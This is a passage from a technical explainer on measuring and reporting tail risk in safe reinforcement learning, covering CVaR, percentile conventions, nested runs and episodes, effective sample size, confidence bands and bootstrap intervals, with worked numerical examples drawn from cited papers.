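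The percentile of a total cost can exceed the sum of the percentiles of its parts. Suppose a robot may enter a hazard or hit a moving object, and each happens independently in 4% of episodes and adds a cost of 100. The 95th percentile of the cost from each source is 0, since 96% of episodes are free of it. But only 0.96 × 0.96 = 92.16% of episodes are free of both, so the 95th percentile of the total cost is 100, while the separate percentiles add up to 0.

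For one source, the worst 5% of episodes consists of the 4% with a cost of 100 and another 1% with no cost, so the CVaR is 80. For the total, the worst 5% consists of 0.16% with a cost of 200 and 4.84% with a cost of 100, so the CVaR is 103.2. This is below the sum of the two separate CVaRs, 80 + 80 = 160, so that sum is a valid but loose upper limit.

The CVaR of total cost is always at most the CVaR of hazard cost plus the CVaR of collision cost. In the worst 5% of episodes by total cost, the average total is the average hazard cost plus the average collision cost. That average hazard cost cannot exceed the average over the worst 5% of episodes by hazard cost, because no group of the same size has a higher one, and the same is true of collisions. If the cutoff falls among tied episodes, the argument still works with one of them counted in part.

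*Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* gives a comparable example with bonds. It criticizes textbooks for usually demonstrating value at risk on bell-shaped distributions, one of the few cases where it is subadditive, which leaves readers believing that it always is. Subadditivity is important to a bank that combines the risks of many departments, but it matters little when a paper compares algorithms on one total cost. A better reason to prefer CVaR in such a paper is that it is sensitive to severity.

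### What α means, and which tail

Papers use the symbol α differently. Yang and colleagues, and Tetteh and Fleming, use it for the tail fraction, so the average over the worst tenth of episodes is CVaR₀.₁. Montenegro and colleagues, and Chow and colleagues in their main definition, use it for the confidence level, which is the share of episodes below the cutoff, so the same average is CVaR₀.₉. Rockafellar and Uryasev call the confidence level β and use α for an amount of money.

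Tetteh and Fleming would therefore write "the worst tenth of episodes cost at most 25 on average" as CVaR₀.₁(C) ≤ 25, while Montenegro and colleagues would write it as CVaR₀.₉(C) ≤ 25. Confusing the two conventions can change whether a policy appears to meet its budget. In the 90-and-10 data, CVaR₀.₉ is 100, which is over budget, if 0.9 is a confidence level. If 0.9 is a tail fraction, CVaR₀.₉ is the average of the worst 90 episodes, which is 1,000/90 = 11.1 and within budget. Likewise, Yang and colleagues describe WCSAC with α = 0.9 as almost risk-neutral, but a reader used to the other convention would think it was strict.

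A reader can usually tell the convention from the formula. A factor of 1/α means that α is the tail fraction, and 1/(1 − α) means that it is the confidence level. A table with several levels can also show which convention is used, because the tail average must rise as the tail gets smaller. For plain SAC, Yang and colleagues list 24.1 at 0.9, 42.8 at 0.5 and 56.5 at 0.1, so their levels must be tail fractions.

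The CVaR formula is more reliable than the text around it. Chow and colleagues use the factor 1/(1 − α) but describe the result as the average of the worst α-fraction of losses. At their level of 0.95, that description would cover the worst 95% of outcomes, when the formula covers only the worst 5%. They also swap the meanings of their symbols between problems. In their CVaR problem, α is a probability and β is a cost limit, but they reverse these in their problem with a limit on the probability of high cost. They then switch them back in a footnote to their first experiment.

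Return adds another complication because its bad end is the low one. The average return of the worst tenth of episodes is

(1/0.1) ∫ q_R(u) du, with u running from 0 to 0.1,

where q_R is the percentile of return. Alternatively, one can treat −R as a cost and use its upper tail. Chow and colleagues do this for an advertising system, where R is the discounted number of clicks from one user. They require CVaR₀.₉₅(−R) ≤ −0.12, with 0.95 as the confidence level, which means that the worst 5% of users must average at least 0.12 clicks.

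Their results show how easily the two tails of the return distribution can be confused. For one policy, they list a mean return of 0.287 and a value at risk of 1.795. This value at risk cannot be the 5th percentile of return, because at least 95% of users would then have a return of 1.795 or more and the mean would be at least 1.7. It may be a percentile from the upper tail.

### Training on a tail and measuring it afterwards

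A tail statistic can be a constraint during training, a measurement of the finished policy, or both. Chow and colleagues separated these two uses in their experiments. They studied two training problems that minimise expected cost, one with a limit on the CVaR of cost and the other with a chance constraint. The chance constraint limits the probability that cost reaches a threshold, which in effect limits a percentile.

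Their simplest algorithm for the CVaR problem starts each update by running a batch of episodes with the current policy. It raises ν, its estimate of the 95th percentile, if more than 5% of the episodes reached it, and lowers ν otherwise. It then changes the policy to make costly episodes less likely, adding a penalty to each episode whose cost exceeds ν, in proportion to the excess. Finally, it raises the Lagrange multiplier if the estimated CVaR is over the limit. For the chance constraint, the algorithm needs no ν and gives every episode that reaches the threshold the same penalty, however high its cost. The constraint therefore gives the agent no incentive to make a bad episode less severe unless the agent can bring its cost below the threshold.

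They tested this on a buyer who faces a price that doubles or halves at random and must decide when to pay. The cost limit was 3, at a confidence level of 0.95. After training, they froze each policy and simulated 10,000 purchases. Without any constraint, an actor-critic algorithm (one that learns to predict future cost as it improves the policy) had a 95th percentile cost of 3.22. With the chance constraint, this fell to 2.30, but the average of the worst 5% of costs rose from 3.33 to 4.01. With a CVaR constraint, that average was 2.21.

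The chance constraint worked as designed, but the tail beyond the percentile was worse than with no constraint. This does not always happen. With the simpler algorithm described above, the chance constraint gave a worst-5% average of 2.06, nearly the same as the 2.00 from the CVaR constraint. Chow and colleagues describe only one converged policy per algorithm, so the results show that both outcomes are possible but give little evidence of how often to expect either.

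Readers also cannot infer the finished policy's tail from the limit used in training. The policy with an average of 2.00 had a limit of 3, and Chow and colleagues attribute the gap to the algorithm settling on a locally optimal solution. They prove only that their algorithms converge to locally optimal policies under certain assumptions. Montenegro and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum when the constraint is on expected cost, but they say the proof does not extend in general to CVaR and other risk measures.

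During training, many deep-learning methods use a critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current situation and a proposed action, instead of computing the CVaR of whole episodes. The critic's prediction differs from a test measurement in several ways.

WCSAC's critic uses a discount factor of 0.99, so each step counts 1% less than the one before. At a cost of 1 each, 25 unsafe steps at the start of an episode add up to 22.2, while the same 25 steps beginning at step 500 add up to 0.15. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100. The 141.8 that Yang and colleagues measured for SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth is therefore not a discounted cost, and no accurate critic with this discount factor could have predicted it.

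A critic also predicts only future cost. If a robot has already accumulated a cost of 24 and the predicted CVaR of its future cost is 10, the prediction is within a limit of 25, but the predicted CVaR for the whole episode is 34. Chow and colleagues deal with this in their actor-critic algorithms by adding a running account of cost to what the agent observes. They cite earlier proofs that an optimal policy for a CVaR constraint can be based on only the time, the current state and the cost so far. The remaining budget that Tetteh and Fleming added to the agent's input is similar. It starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 for each unit of cost, and once it is negative a penalty replaces the reward.

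The critic may also assume the wrong shape for the cost distribution. WCSAC assumes a normal distribution, for which the average of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. The 90-and-10 costs have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, so even with those values estimated correctly and no discounting, WCSAC's estimate would be 62.6, while the true value is 100. Tetteh and Fleming tried a critic that predicts 32 quantiles of future cost and averages the highest ones. This critic doesn't assume a shape, but its predictions are still discounted.

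Some methods use the costs of complete training episodes to avoid these problems. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's experiments, the multiplier depended on the CVaR of the ten most recent episodes. The worst tenth of ten episodes is a single episode, so this CVaR was just the highest of the ten costs. The policy was also still exploring and changing during those episodes.

Even when an algorithm trains on the tail, the finished policy needs a separate test, which papers do not always report. Tetteh and Fleming point out that *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses the CVaR of episodic cost to adjust its multiplier but reports the mean in its Safety-Gymnasium tables.

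## Episodes, training runs or tasks: which distribution a percentile describes

Suppose a paper reports that an algorithm's 5th percentile return is 40. If the researchers ranked the test episodes of one trained policy, about 95% of that policy's episodes have a return of at least 40. If they trained the algorithm 100 times and ranked the 100 policies by average return, about 95% of the policies average at least 40, although any of them may have far worse episodes. A percentile or a CVaR is therefore incomplete unless the paper states its population, meaning the set of outcomes that the researchers ranked.

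### Populations and decisions

| Population | What a bad 5th percentile means | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes of one trained policy | This policy sometimes performs badly | Whether to deploy this policy |
| Policies from repeated training | Training sometimes produces a bad policy | Whether to adopt the algorithm and train it anew |
| Moments within training | Performance sometimes collapses during learning | Whether to let the agent learn on a real machine |
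| Tasks | The algorithm fails on some tasks | Whether to use it for a new task |
| Plausible models of the environment | The policy would do badly if the environment were different from the best guess | Whether to trust a policy learned from limited data |

A company that buys a finished robot controller needs the distribution over that controller's episodes. A company that retrains the controller for every new warehouse gets a new policy each time, so it also needs to know how often training goes wrong.

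Tanaka and Mahmood average each training run's return over all its episodes, then take the 5th and 95th percentiles over 100 runs, so their percentiles describe training runs. Since about 30% of their PPO runs on the pendulum task failed, the 5th percentile there is a failed run and doesn't measure how often a policy that did learn the task lets the pendulum fall. Because each average includes the early episodes, when the agent is still unskilled, these percentiles are most relevant to an agent that has to work while it learns.

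Google's *RLiable* (2021), a post introducing software for evaluating reinforcement learning, points out that the median score over a set of tasks stays the same even if up to half of the tasks have a score of zero. A low percentile would reveal those failures. But benchmark designers choose tasks by hand, so a 10th percentile over 24 tasks describes only those tasks and may be a poor guide to performance on a 25th. The same applies to the CRAX finding that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 96% of tasks.

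### A scheme for time, runs and episodes

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed what seems to be the first systematic scheme for separating these populations. They measure each distribution's dispersion, or how wide it is, with the interquartile range (the 75th percentile minus the 25th), and its risk, or how bad its lower tail is, with CVaR. They apply both measures to changes over time within a run, to differences between runs, and to repeated trials of a fixed policy, which they call rollouts.

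| | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Across time, within a run | Interquartile range of changes in performance, within a sliding window | CVaR of changes between evaluations, and CVaR of drawdown |
| Across runs | Interquartile range of performance, after smoothing each run's curve | CVaR of final performance |
| Across rollouts of one policy | Interquartile range of rollout performance | CVaR of rollout performance |

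Drawdown is the fall from the best performance so far. If successive evaluations during a run give average returns of 10, 40, 37, 34, 31 and 50, the largest fall between neighbouring evaluations is 3, but the drawdown at the fifth evaluation is 9. Chan and colleagues include both measures because an agent can lose a skill suddenly or gradually.

They tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy, each 1,000 steps long. They also analysed four variants of deep Q-learning on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. To combine tasks, they ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks. On the robots, the algorithms SAC and TD3 had similar median performance during training, the best of the five. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every training measure, but both ranked relatively poorly on reliability across rollouts.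 An algorithm can therefore train consistently and still produce policies whose episodes vary a lot. Average ranks don't show how large these differences are.

Chan and colleagues do not state which tail fraction they used. The default is 0.05 in *RL Reliability*, a version of their software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning tools. The worst 5% of 30 runs is 1.5 runs, and the worst 5% of five runs is 0.25 of a run. With five runs, the CVaR at any tail fraction up to 0.2 is the result of the worst run.

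Researchers also have to specify what counts as a single outcome. Eckel and colleagues, who measure the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps, take the highest value in each batch of training episodes and then average the worst tenth of batches. On PointGoal1, TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per batch and SAC-Lagrangian only one. If episodes within a batch are independent, the worst tenth of ten-episode maxima corresponds to roughly the worst 1% of single episodes. In the last third of training, the average was 0.39 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.10 for SAC-Lagrangian, a gap probably due in part to the difference in batch size. On the hardest level of a simpler task, CPO had 0.20 and WCSAC 0.50. CPO's better result is more convincing because it was the one with ten episodes per batch, which biased the comparison against it.

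### Percentiles over models of the environment

In Bayesian and offline reinforcement learning, the percentile in the "percentile criterion" is taken over possible models of the environment, not over episodes, training runs or tasks. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, without trying actions. The data may be too sparse to determine how the environment responds to each action, so a Bayesian method keeps a range of possible models and weights each one by how plausible it is given the data. This weighting is called the posterior.

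*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) uses two thought experiments to distinguish internal uncertainty from parametric uncertainty. In the first, a fixed policy runs many times in a single known environment, and internal uncertainty is the variation in return caused by chance events. In the second, the same policy runs many times in each of several environments drawn from the posterior, and parametric uncertainty is the variation in average return between environments.

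The percentile criterion deals with parametric uncertainty. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues credit it to Delage and Mannor (2010), who choose a policy and a number y so as to

maximise y subject to P(E[R | M] ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

Here M is a model drawn from the posterior, and E[R | M] is the policy's average discounted return if M is correct. With ε = 0.05, y is the 5th percentile, across models, of the discounted return averaged over episodes. Value at risk has the same form, but Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that it usually describes internal uncertainty.

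An example from Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, makes it possible to compare the two kinds of percentile directly. From the starting state, the environment moves to one of three end states, with returns of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The probability p of reaching the bad state is unknown. Under their posterior it averages 1/21, and the probability that p is at most x is 1 − (1 − x)²⁰. The average return is 0.25 − 1.25p, which gives:

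| Level | Average return, ranked over models | Return of one episode, ranked over episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 1st percentile | −0.01 | −1 |

The ranking over models looks worse at the 20th percentile, but the ranking over episodes looks much worse at the 1st, so neither is simply a more cautious version of the other. With more data, the range of plausible models would shrink until every percentile over models was close to the true average return, but an episode could still end in the bad state.

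Finding the best policy under the percentile criterion is NP-hard in general. Many methods therefore construct a set of models that probably contains the true one and plan for the worst model in the set. Lobo and colleagues' example shows how pessimistic this can be. They report a 20th percentile of 0.17, slightly above the exact 0.15, while the worst model in a standard set gives only 0.025. Their method estimates a percentile at each step of planning, without constructing such a set.

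Other statistics can also be computed over models. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method that draws N models, finds the k in which the policy has the lowest average return, and picks one of those k at random. For suitable k and N, this approximates CVaR over models. As ε shrinks to zero, only the worst possible model counts. This is useless for the kind of posterior in Lobo and colleagues' example, because that posterior rules out no transition probabilities.

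A percentile over models can encourage risk-taking. *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) recommends low percentiles early in learning, when all actions are poorly understood, and higher ones later, so that the agent tries actions it still knows little about. The paper also shows that averaging over models can be dangerous, because the average may favour an action that traps the agent permanently in a bad state in some plausible models.

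Safety-Gymnasium results do not involve this kind of uncertainty, because the benchmark tests the policy in its own simulator. The uncertainty returns when someone moves the policy to a real robot.

### Pooling episodes or averaging over runs

Researchers who train several policies and test each on many episodes have to combine the results. Consider two hypothetical methods, A and B, each with three training runs, 100 test episodes per run, and a cost budget of 25. With A, every episode has a cost of 60 in one run and 0 in the other two. B also has 100 episodes with a cost of 60, but they are spread almost evenly across its three runs (33, 33 and 34), and its other episodes have a cost of 0.

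| Statistic | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost of each run | 0, 0, 60 | 19.8, 19.8, 20.4 |
| Mean of all 300 episodes | 20 | 20 |
| Worst tenth of all 300 episodes | 60 | 60 |
| Worst tenth of each run, averaged over runs | 20 | 60 |
| Highest mean cost of any run | 60 | 20.4 |

The pooled distributions are identical, with 200 episodes at 0 and 100 at 60, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the methods or show that all of A's bad episodes come from one policy. Averaging the runs' worst tenths puts A within budget and B far over it, but doesn't show that one of A's policies exceeds the budget in every episode. Taking the highest mean cost of any run puts A over budget and B within it, but doesn't show that every one of B's policies exceeds the budget in about a third of its episodes.

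Someone who can test policies before deploying them would prefer A, because a few test episodes would reveal the bad policy. Someone who must train once and deploy without testing faces an estimated one-in-three chance of a cost of 60 in the first episode with either method. The methods differ in later episodes, since a policy from A either always fails or never fails.

When all runs have the same number of episodes, the average of the runs' worst tenths can't exceed the pooled worst tenth. Together, the runs' worst tenths make up a tenth of all episodes, and the pooled figure uses the tenth with the highest costs. With n runs, the average can be as low as 1/n of the pooled figure, as it is for A.

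Pooling episodes and averaging over runs can give very different figures, which matters when comparing papers. Yang and colleagues pooled 300 episodes from three runs to get a worst-tenth average of 141.8 for SAC-Lagrangian. Tetteh and Fleming average over runs, which would have given between 47 and 142 for the same episodes. Their own figure of 139 for CPO on PointGoal1 would have been at least 139 if they had pooled the episodes, and possibly much higher.

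Eckel and colleagues report a real case that resembles A. In their Circle2D task, an agent has to get close to the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden region, and the cost limit is 5. On one level, the cost of WCSAC's worst half of episodes averaged 3.64 over three runs, and its return was the highest of any algorithm within the limit. But Eckel and colleagues explain that WCSAC ignored the forbidden region in some runs and had a cost of 0 in others. Since the three runs' worst-half costs add up to 10.92 and at least one of them is 0, at least one of the others must be 5.46 or more, which is over the limit.

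### Two failed runs out of 25

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, apply Chan and colleagues' scheme to agents that defend simulated computer networks. Their score is the average number of compromised computers per time step, so lower is better. They train 25 policies in each setting, test each for 1,000 episodes, and use a tail fraction of 0.05. They report risk across rollouts and dispersion across runs and time, but not risk across runs.

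The paper's formula for risk across rollouts is ambiguous about whether it measures variation between rollouts or between training runs. The accompanying text refers to repeated trials of a trained policy, but the formula takes CVaR over a set of average returns, and the paper uses the same notation elsewhere for one average per training run. If the notation has that meaning here, the CVaR would describe the worst training runs.

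The results imply that the risk Bates and colleagues report must be an average of the individual policies' tails. In one setting, the agent defends 50 computers, moves before the attacker, and gets a reward for every step on which no computer is compromised. Of the 25 policies, 23 were optimal, with a score of 0, but the average over all 25 was 1.36, so the other two must have averaged 17 compromised computers. The worst 5% of runs, or of the pooled episodes, would therefore average at least 17. The reported risk, averaged over five network sizes, is 0.28. Even if the other four sizes contributed nothing, the risk for the 50-computer network would be about 1.4, far below 17.

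Bates and colleagues chose two of the scheme's measures, and neither shows these failures clearly. Averaging over runs dilutes them, and the interquartile range ignores the worst quarter of runs, so two bad runs out of 25 have little effect on it. Fortunately, the paper also reports the number of optimal runs for this network. Risk across runs, which they left out, would have shown the problem directly.

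Bates and colleagues conclude that rewards given only for a clear success reduce risk compared with the usual detailed penalties. This holds on average in their simpler simulator. In MiniCAGE, a more realistic one, the success-only reward had a better mean score than the standard reward (1.29 versus 1.41, where lower is better) but a worse average over the worst 5% (3.11 versus 2.02).

### What 300 episodes from three runs are worth

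If each episode has a new random layout, 100 episodes of one policy are 100 separate tests of that policy. They are much weaker evidence about the algorithm, because all 100 share the same initial weights and training experience. If training happened to produce an unsafe policy, running more episodes can't show whether another training run would do better.

Statisticians call such data nested, because the episodes sit inside runs. A simple model writes the cost of episode j from run i as

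C_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij,

where μ is the algorithm's average cost over all possible runs, a_i is how far policy i's own average lies from μ, and e_ij is the remaining variation between episodes. Let σ_b² be the variance of a_i, between runs, and σ_w² the variance of e_ij, within a run. With n independent runs of m episodes each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm).

More episodes reduce only the second term. Suppose both standard deviations are 20, so both variances are 400. Three runs of 100 episodes give 400/3 + 400/300 = 134.7, so the mean has a standard error (its typical error as an estimate of μ) of 11.6. Treating the 300 episodes as independent would instead give 800/300 = 2.7 and a standard error of 1.6. With a mean cost of 20 and a budget of 25, a standard error of 1.6 would suggest that the algorithm is safely within budget on average, but the correct value of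 11.6 makes this very uncertain.

The effective sample size is the number of fully independent episodes, each from its own training run, that would estimate the mean equally well. It depends on the within-run correlation

ρ = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²),

which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between runs. Setting (σ_b² + σ_w²)/n_eff equal to the variance of the mean gives

n_eff = nm/(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

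In the example ρ is 0.5, so n_eff = 300/(1 + 99 × 0.5) = 5.9, and the 300 episodes are equivalent to about six independent ones. Testing the same three policies for a million episodes each would barely increase n_eff, because it cannot exceed n/ρ = 6.

Method A's episodes don't vary within a run, so ρ is 1 and its 300 episodes carry only as much information as three independent ones. Method B's runs have nearly the same mean, so ρ appears to be close to 0 and its episodes carry almost as much information as 300 independent ones. However, three runs are too few to estimate ρ well, so the similarity between B's runs could be luck.

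These formulas assume that the runs are independent. If a researcher tests every policy on the same set of layouts, an unusually difficult set raises the cost of all the runs together, which the formulas do not account for. The effective sample size also applies only to the mean. A percentile or CVaR needs a separate one, which depends on how the rare bad episodes are distributed over the runs.

Bates and colleagues' results on a 50-computer network show that real data can come close to Method A. The two failed policies averaged 17 compromised computers, and the reported risk implies that their worst 5% of episodes averaged at most about 18. Episodes of the same policy evidently differed little, so nearly all the variation was between policies. The 25,000 test episodes therefore gave little more information about the algorithm's average score than 25 independent episodes would have.

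## Spread across runs, uncertainty about the average, and discarded runs

Training more policies gives researchers a more precise estimate of an algorithm's average, but it doesn't make the policies more alike. Many papers plot a learning curve, a line showing the average over runs at each point in training, with a shaded band around it. The band may show how much the runs differ or how precisely the researchers know the average. A reader who confuses the two can badly misjudge how often training produces an unsafe policy.

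### Two meanings of a shaded band

The standard deviation measures spread. For n runs with values x_i and mean x̄, it is

s = √( Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

The range between two percentiles, such as the 5th and the 95th, also measures spread. The standard error, s/√n, measures uncertainty about the average. So does a 95% confidence interval, which is computed so that, over repeated experiments, 95% of such intervals contain the true average.

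Suppose five training runs produce policies with mean costs of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and the budget is 25. The researcher then trains more policies and keeps getting the same five values in equal proportions, so that 20 runs contain four of each and 100 runs contain 20 of each:

| Runs | Mean | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Standard error | 95% confidence interval | Policies over budget |
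|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 7.9 | 10 to 30 | 3.5 | 10.2 to 29.8 | 20% |
| 20 | 20 | 7.3 | 10 to 30 | 1.6 | 16.6 to 23.4 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 7.1 | 10 to 30 | 0.7 | 18.6 to 21.4 | 20% |

With 100 runs, the confidence interval is well within the budget, so the researcher can be confident that the algorithm is safe on average. But a fifth of its policies still exceed the budget, and training another thousand would not change that fraction. Someone who mistook the interval for the range of the runs would conclude that almost every policy is safe.

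The opposite mistake is to treat a standard deviation as uncertainty about the average. With enough runs, the difference between two algorithms' averages may be clear even if their standard deviation ranges overlap heavily.

Readers can't tell the two kinds of band apart by their width. With five runs, the confidence interval above extends 9.8 on either side of the mean, which is more than the standard deviation. With 100 runs, it extends only 1.4. If a caption identifies the band as a standard error and gives the number of runs, n, readers can multiply the standard error by √n to recover the standard deviation.

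### What a hundred runs look like

The standard deviation is a good summary of spread when the values follow a bell curve, or normal distribution. To check whether training runs do, Tanaka and Mahmood trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks and tested each set of 100 average returns for departures from normality. Only about 32% of the sets showed no significant departure. Some distributions were roughly bell-shaped, some were lopsided, and some had two separate peaks.

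The standard deviation isn't necessarily misleading in the other 68%, because a test on 100 runs can detect departures too small to matter. It is most misleading when the results have two peaks, as on the pendulum task, where about 30% of PPO runs failed. Tanaka and Mahmood found that the range within one standard deviation of the mean included none of the failed runs.

In a simplified example, 30% of runs have a return of 0 and 70% have a return of 100. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is about 46, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean covers 24 to 116. It excludes every failure and extends above the best return. With only two values, the band misses the failures whenever fewer than half of the runs fail. When the metric is a cost, the band misses the bad runs at the high end. If 30% of runs have a cost of 100 and the rest have none, it covers −16 to 76.

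The comparison with the standard deviation is uneven, because one standard deviation on each side of the mean covers only about 68% of a bell curve, while the alternative that Tanaka and Mahmood propose covers 90% of the runs. A band of 1.645 standard deviations on each side, which covers 90% of a bell curve, would run from −5 to 145 in the example with returns. It would include the failures but also suggest returns far above any the algorithm achieved. Neither standard-deviation band would show that the runs fall into two groups.

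Their alternative is the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles over runs, as a share of the possible range of returns:

(95th percentile − 5th percentile) / (highest return − lowest return).

On the 48 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, returns can range from 0 to 1,000. If the 5th percentile is 200 and the 95th is 900, the measure is 70%. Returns on the other 11 tasks have no obvious limits, so Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest returns they observed in any of their experiments.

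They compared PPO and SAC with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, two algorithms that learn a model of the environment and use it to plan. The table shows the average over 21 tasks, first with the return averaged over all of training and then over only the last 100,000 steps:

| Algorithm | Spread, whole run | Spread, last 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 29.3% | 33.4% |
| SAC | 19.9% | 25.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18.2% | 17.5% |
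| TD-MPC | 12.0% | 10.5% |

The order is the same in both columns, so the differences are not only due to some runs learning faster early on. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest 5% as a reasonable level because it was the highest they found in experiments on supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. They describe this as a heuristic.

A small spread can also mean that every run failed. Tanaka and Mahmood left out 27 of the 48 tasks because at least one algorithm had a 95th percentile return below 200 on each, and runs that all fail tend to have similar returns. PPO was below that level on 26 tasks. Similarly, policies that all drive straight through the hazards may have very consistent costs. Reports of spread should therefore include a measure of level, such as the median. For safety, the 95th percentile of cost over runs is more useful than the width of the range, which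 also grows when a few policies are unusually safe. The 95th percentile would reveal the two failures among the 25 policies that Bates and colleagues trained, since they make up 8% of the total, but it would miss three failures out of 100.

Tanaka and Mahmood acknowledge that they have no theoretical reason for choosing 90%, and that the measure's accuracy depends on the number of runs. With five runs, the 5th and 95th percentiles are the lowest and highest values, unless the software interpolates. They argue that percentiles still describe the observed runs more faithfully than a standard deviation. This is true of those five runs, but a sixth could easily fall outside the range.

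They also considered a tolerance interval, which is designed to cover a stated share of all possible runs and widens when there are few observations, but they rejected it as harder to interpret. The extra width is useful, though, to someone deciding whether to rely on an algorithm after five runs, because it reflects how little five runs can establish about other runs.

### Highlighting whole runs

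A band that shows progress over time has another weakness. Researchers usually compute it pointwise (separately at each time step), so its edges may join values from different runs and follow a path that no run took.

Suppose a researcher divides training into ten stages and trains ten policies. Each policy has a cost of 300 in one stage and 10 in the other nine, and the high-cost stage is different for each policy. The average over policies is then 39 at every stage, so its plot is a flat line, although no policy ever had a cost of 39 and every policy had a severe failure. A pointwise 95th percentile would also be flat, at 300, as if one policy had been unsafe throughout training.

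Tanaka and Mahmood avoid this by ranking whole runs. They calculate each run's average return over all of training, then highlight the learning curves of the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles and draw the others faintly in the background. In the ten-policy example, any highlighted curve would show the jump to 300.

One real example comes from cartpole-balance_sparse, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. The 5th-percentile curve for TD-MPC2 showed failures that readers could not have seen in the usual plots, where the standard-error bands were narrow or barely visible.

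The choice of ranking affects which runs are highlighted. A run that performs well for most of training and collapses at the end may have a middling average, so its curve could stay in the background. Tanaka and Mahmood rank by return, so a researcher who wants to highlight unsafe runs would have to rank by cost instead.

### Where current advice comes from

Much of the current advice on reporting results from a few runs comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021), the paper behind the RLiable software mentioned earlier. The paper is about skill, not safety. Its main case study is Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent has only two to three hours of play to learn each of 26 Atari games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs.

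Researchers usually summarized those results by averaging the runs for each game and taking the median over the 26 games. They scaled the scores so that random play scored 0 and an average human scored 1. To find out how much luck affected this median, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on every game. They then drew small sets of runs at random from the 100, with replacement, and recalculated the median for each set.

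The medians varied so much that some published values were far from the algorithm's typical result. The algorithm DER had a lower published score than OTR, but the larger experiment suggested that DER may be better. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a reliable median would take 50 to 100 runs, more than most research projects can run. In a test where they artificially raised one algorithm's scores, they needed about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement using the median and 100 runs for a 10% improvement.

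The median was also biased, meaning it was wrong on average as well as variable. Suppose an algorithm plays three games. It always scores 0.2 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and it scores either 0 or 2 with equal probability on the third. Its true average on the third game is 1, so the true median over games is 0.3. But with one run per game, the median is 0.2 half the time and 0.3 the other half, so it averages 0.25. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median changed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of SPR's average lead over a competitor.

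Agarwal and colleagues recommended three remedies. The first is to report a stratified bootstrap interval with every overall score. "Stratified" means that the researcher resamples each game's runs separately. For each game, the researcher draws as many runs as there were originally, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher then recalculates the overall score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

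The method was checked by training DER another 100 times and testing how often intervals from small samples of runs contained the score from all 200 runs. The intervals were reliable with about ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three.

These intervals use runs from 26 games. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the bootstrap is less useful with only a few runs on one task, because it assumes the observed runs resemble the full distribution. Suppose an algorithm produces policies with a cost of 10 in 80% of runs and 300 in the rest. About a third of experiments with five runs would contain no run with a cost of 300 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Every resample would then have a mean of 10, so the interval would be 10 to 10. The bootstrap is even less suitable for the highest cost, since no resample can contain a worse run than the original data.

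Two algorithms may differ even when their intervals overlap. Suppose one has a mean cost of 20 and the other 26, each with a standard error of 2. Their 95% intervals are roughly 16 to 24 and 22 to 30. But the difference of 6 has a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, so its interval is about 0.5 to 11.5, which excludes zero. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend calculating an interval for the difference.

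Their second remedy is to plot a score distribution, which shows the fraction of runs above each possible score. With M tasks, N runs per task and scores x_{m,n}, the height of the curve at a score τ is

F̂(τ) = (number of runs with x_{m,n} > τ) / (MN).

A reader can find any percentile from this curve, including those in the tail. Researchers could draw the same plot for cost. If 16 runs on a single task each had a mean cost of 10 and another four each had a mean cost of 300, the curve's height at the budget of 25 would be 0.2, showing that a fifth of the policies exceed the budget.

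Pooling tasks also hides where failures occur. A height of 0.2 could mean that an algorithm always fails on one task in five, or that it fails in a fifth of its runs on every task. A separate plot for each task would show which, but Tanaka and Mahmood point out that their experiments would have needed more than 100 plots.

The third remedy replaces the median with the interquartile mean. The researcher pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that the interquartile mean gave much narrower intervals than the median and needed fewer runs to detect an improvement. Unlike the median, it would also fall sharply if an algorithm scored zero on almost half of the games.

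Agarwal and colleagues also applied their methods to other benchmarks. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 varied games, several published improvements had only a 50% to 70% probability of being better on a randomly chosen game. These results are strong evidence that uncertainty should be reported, but they do not show that the interquartile mean is suitable for safety costs.

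### When the interquartile mean hides unsafe policies

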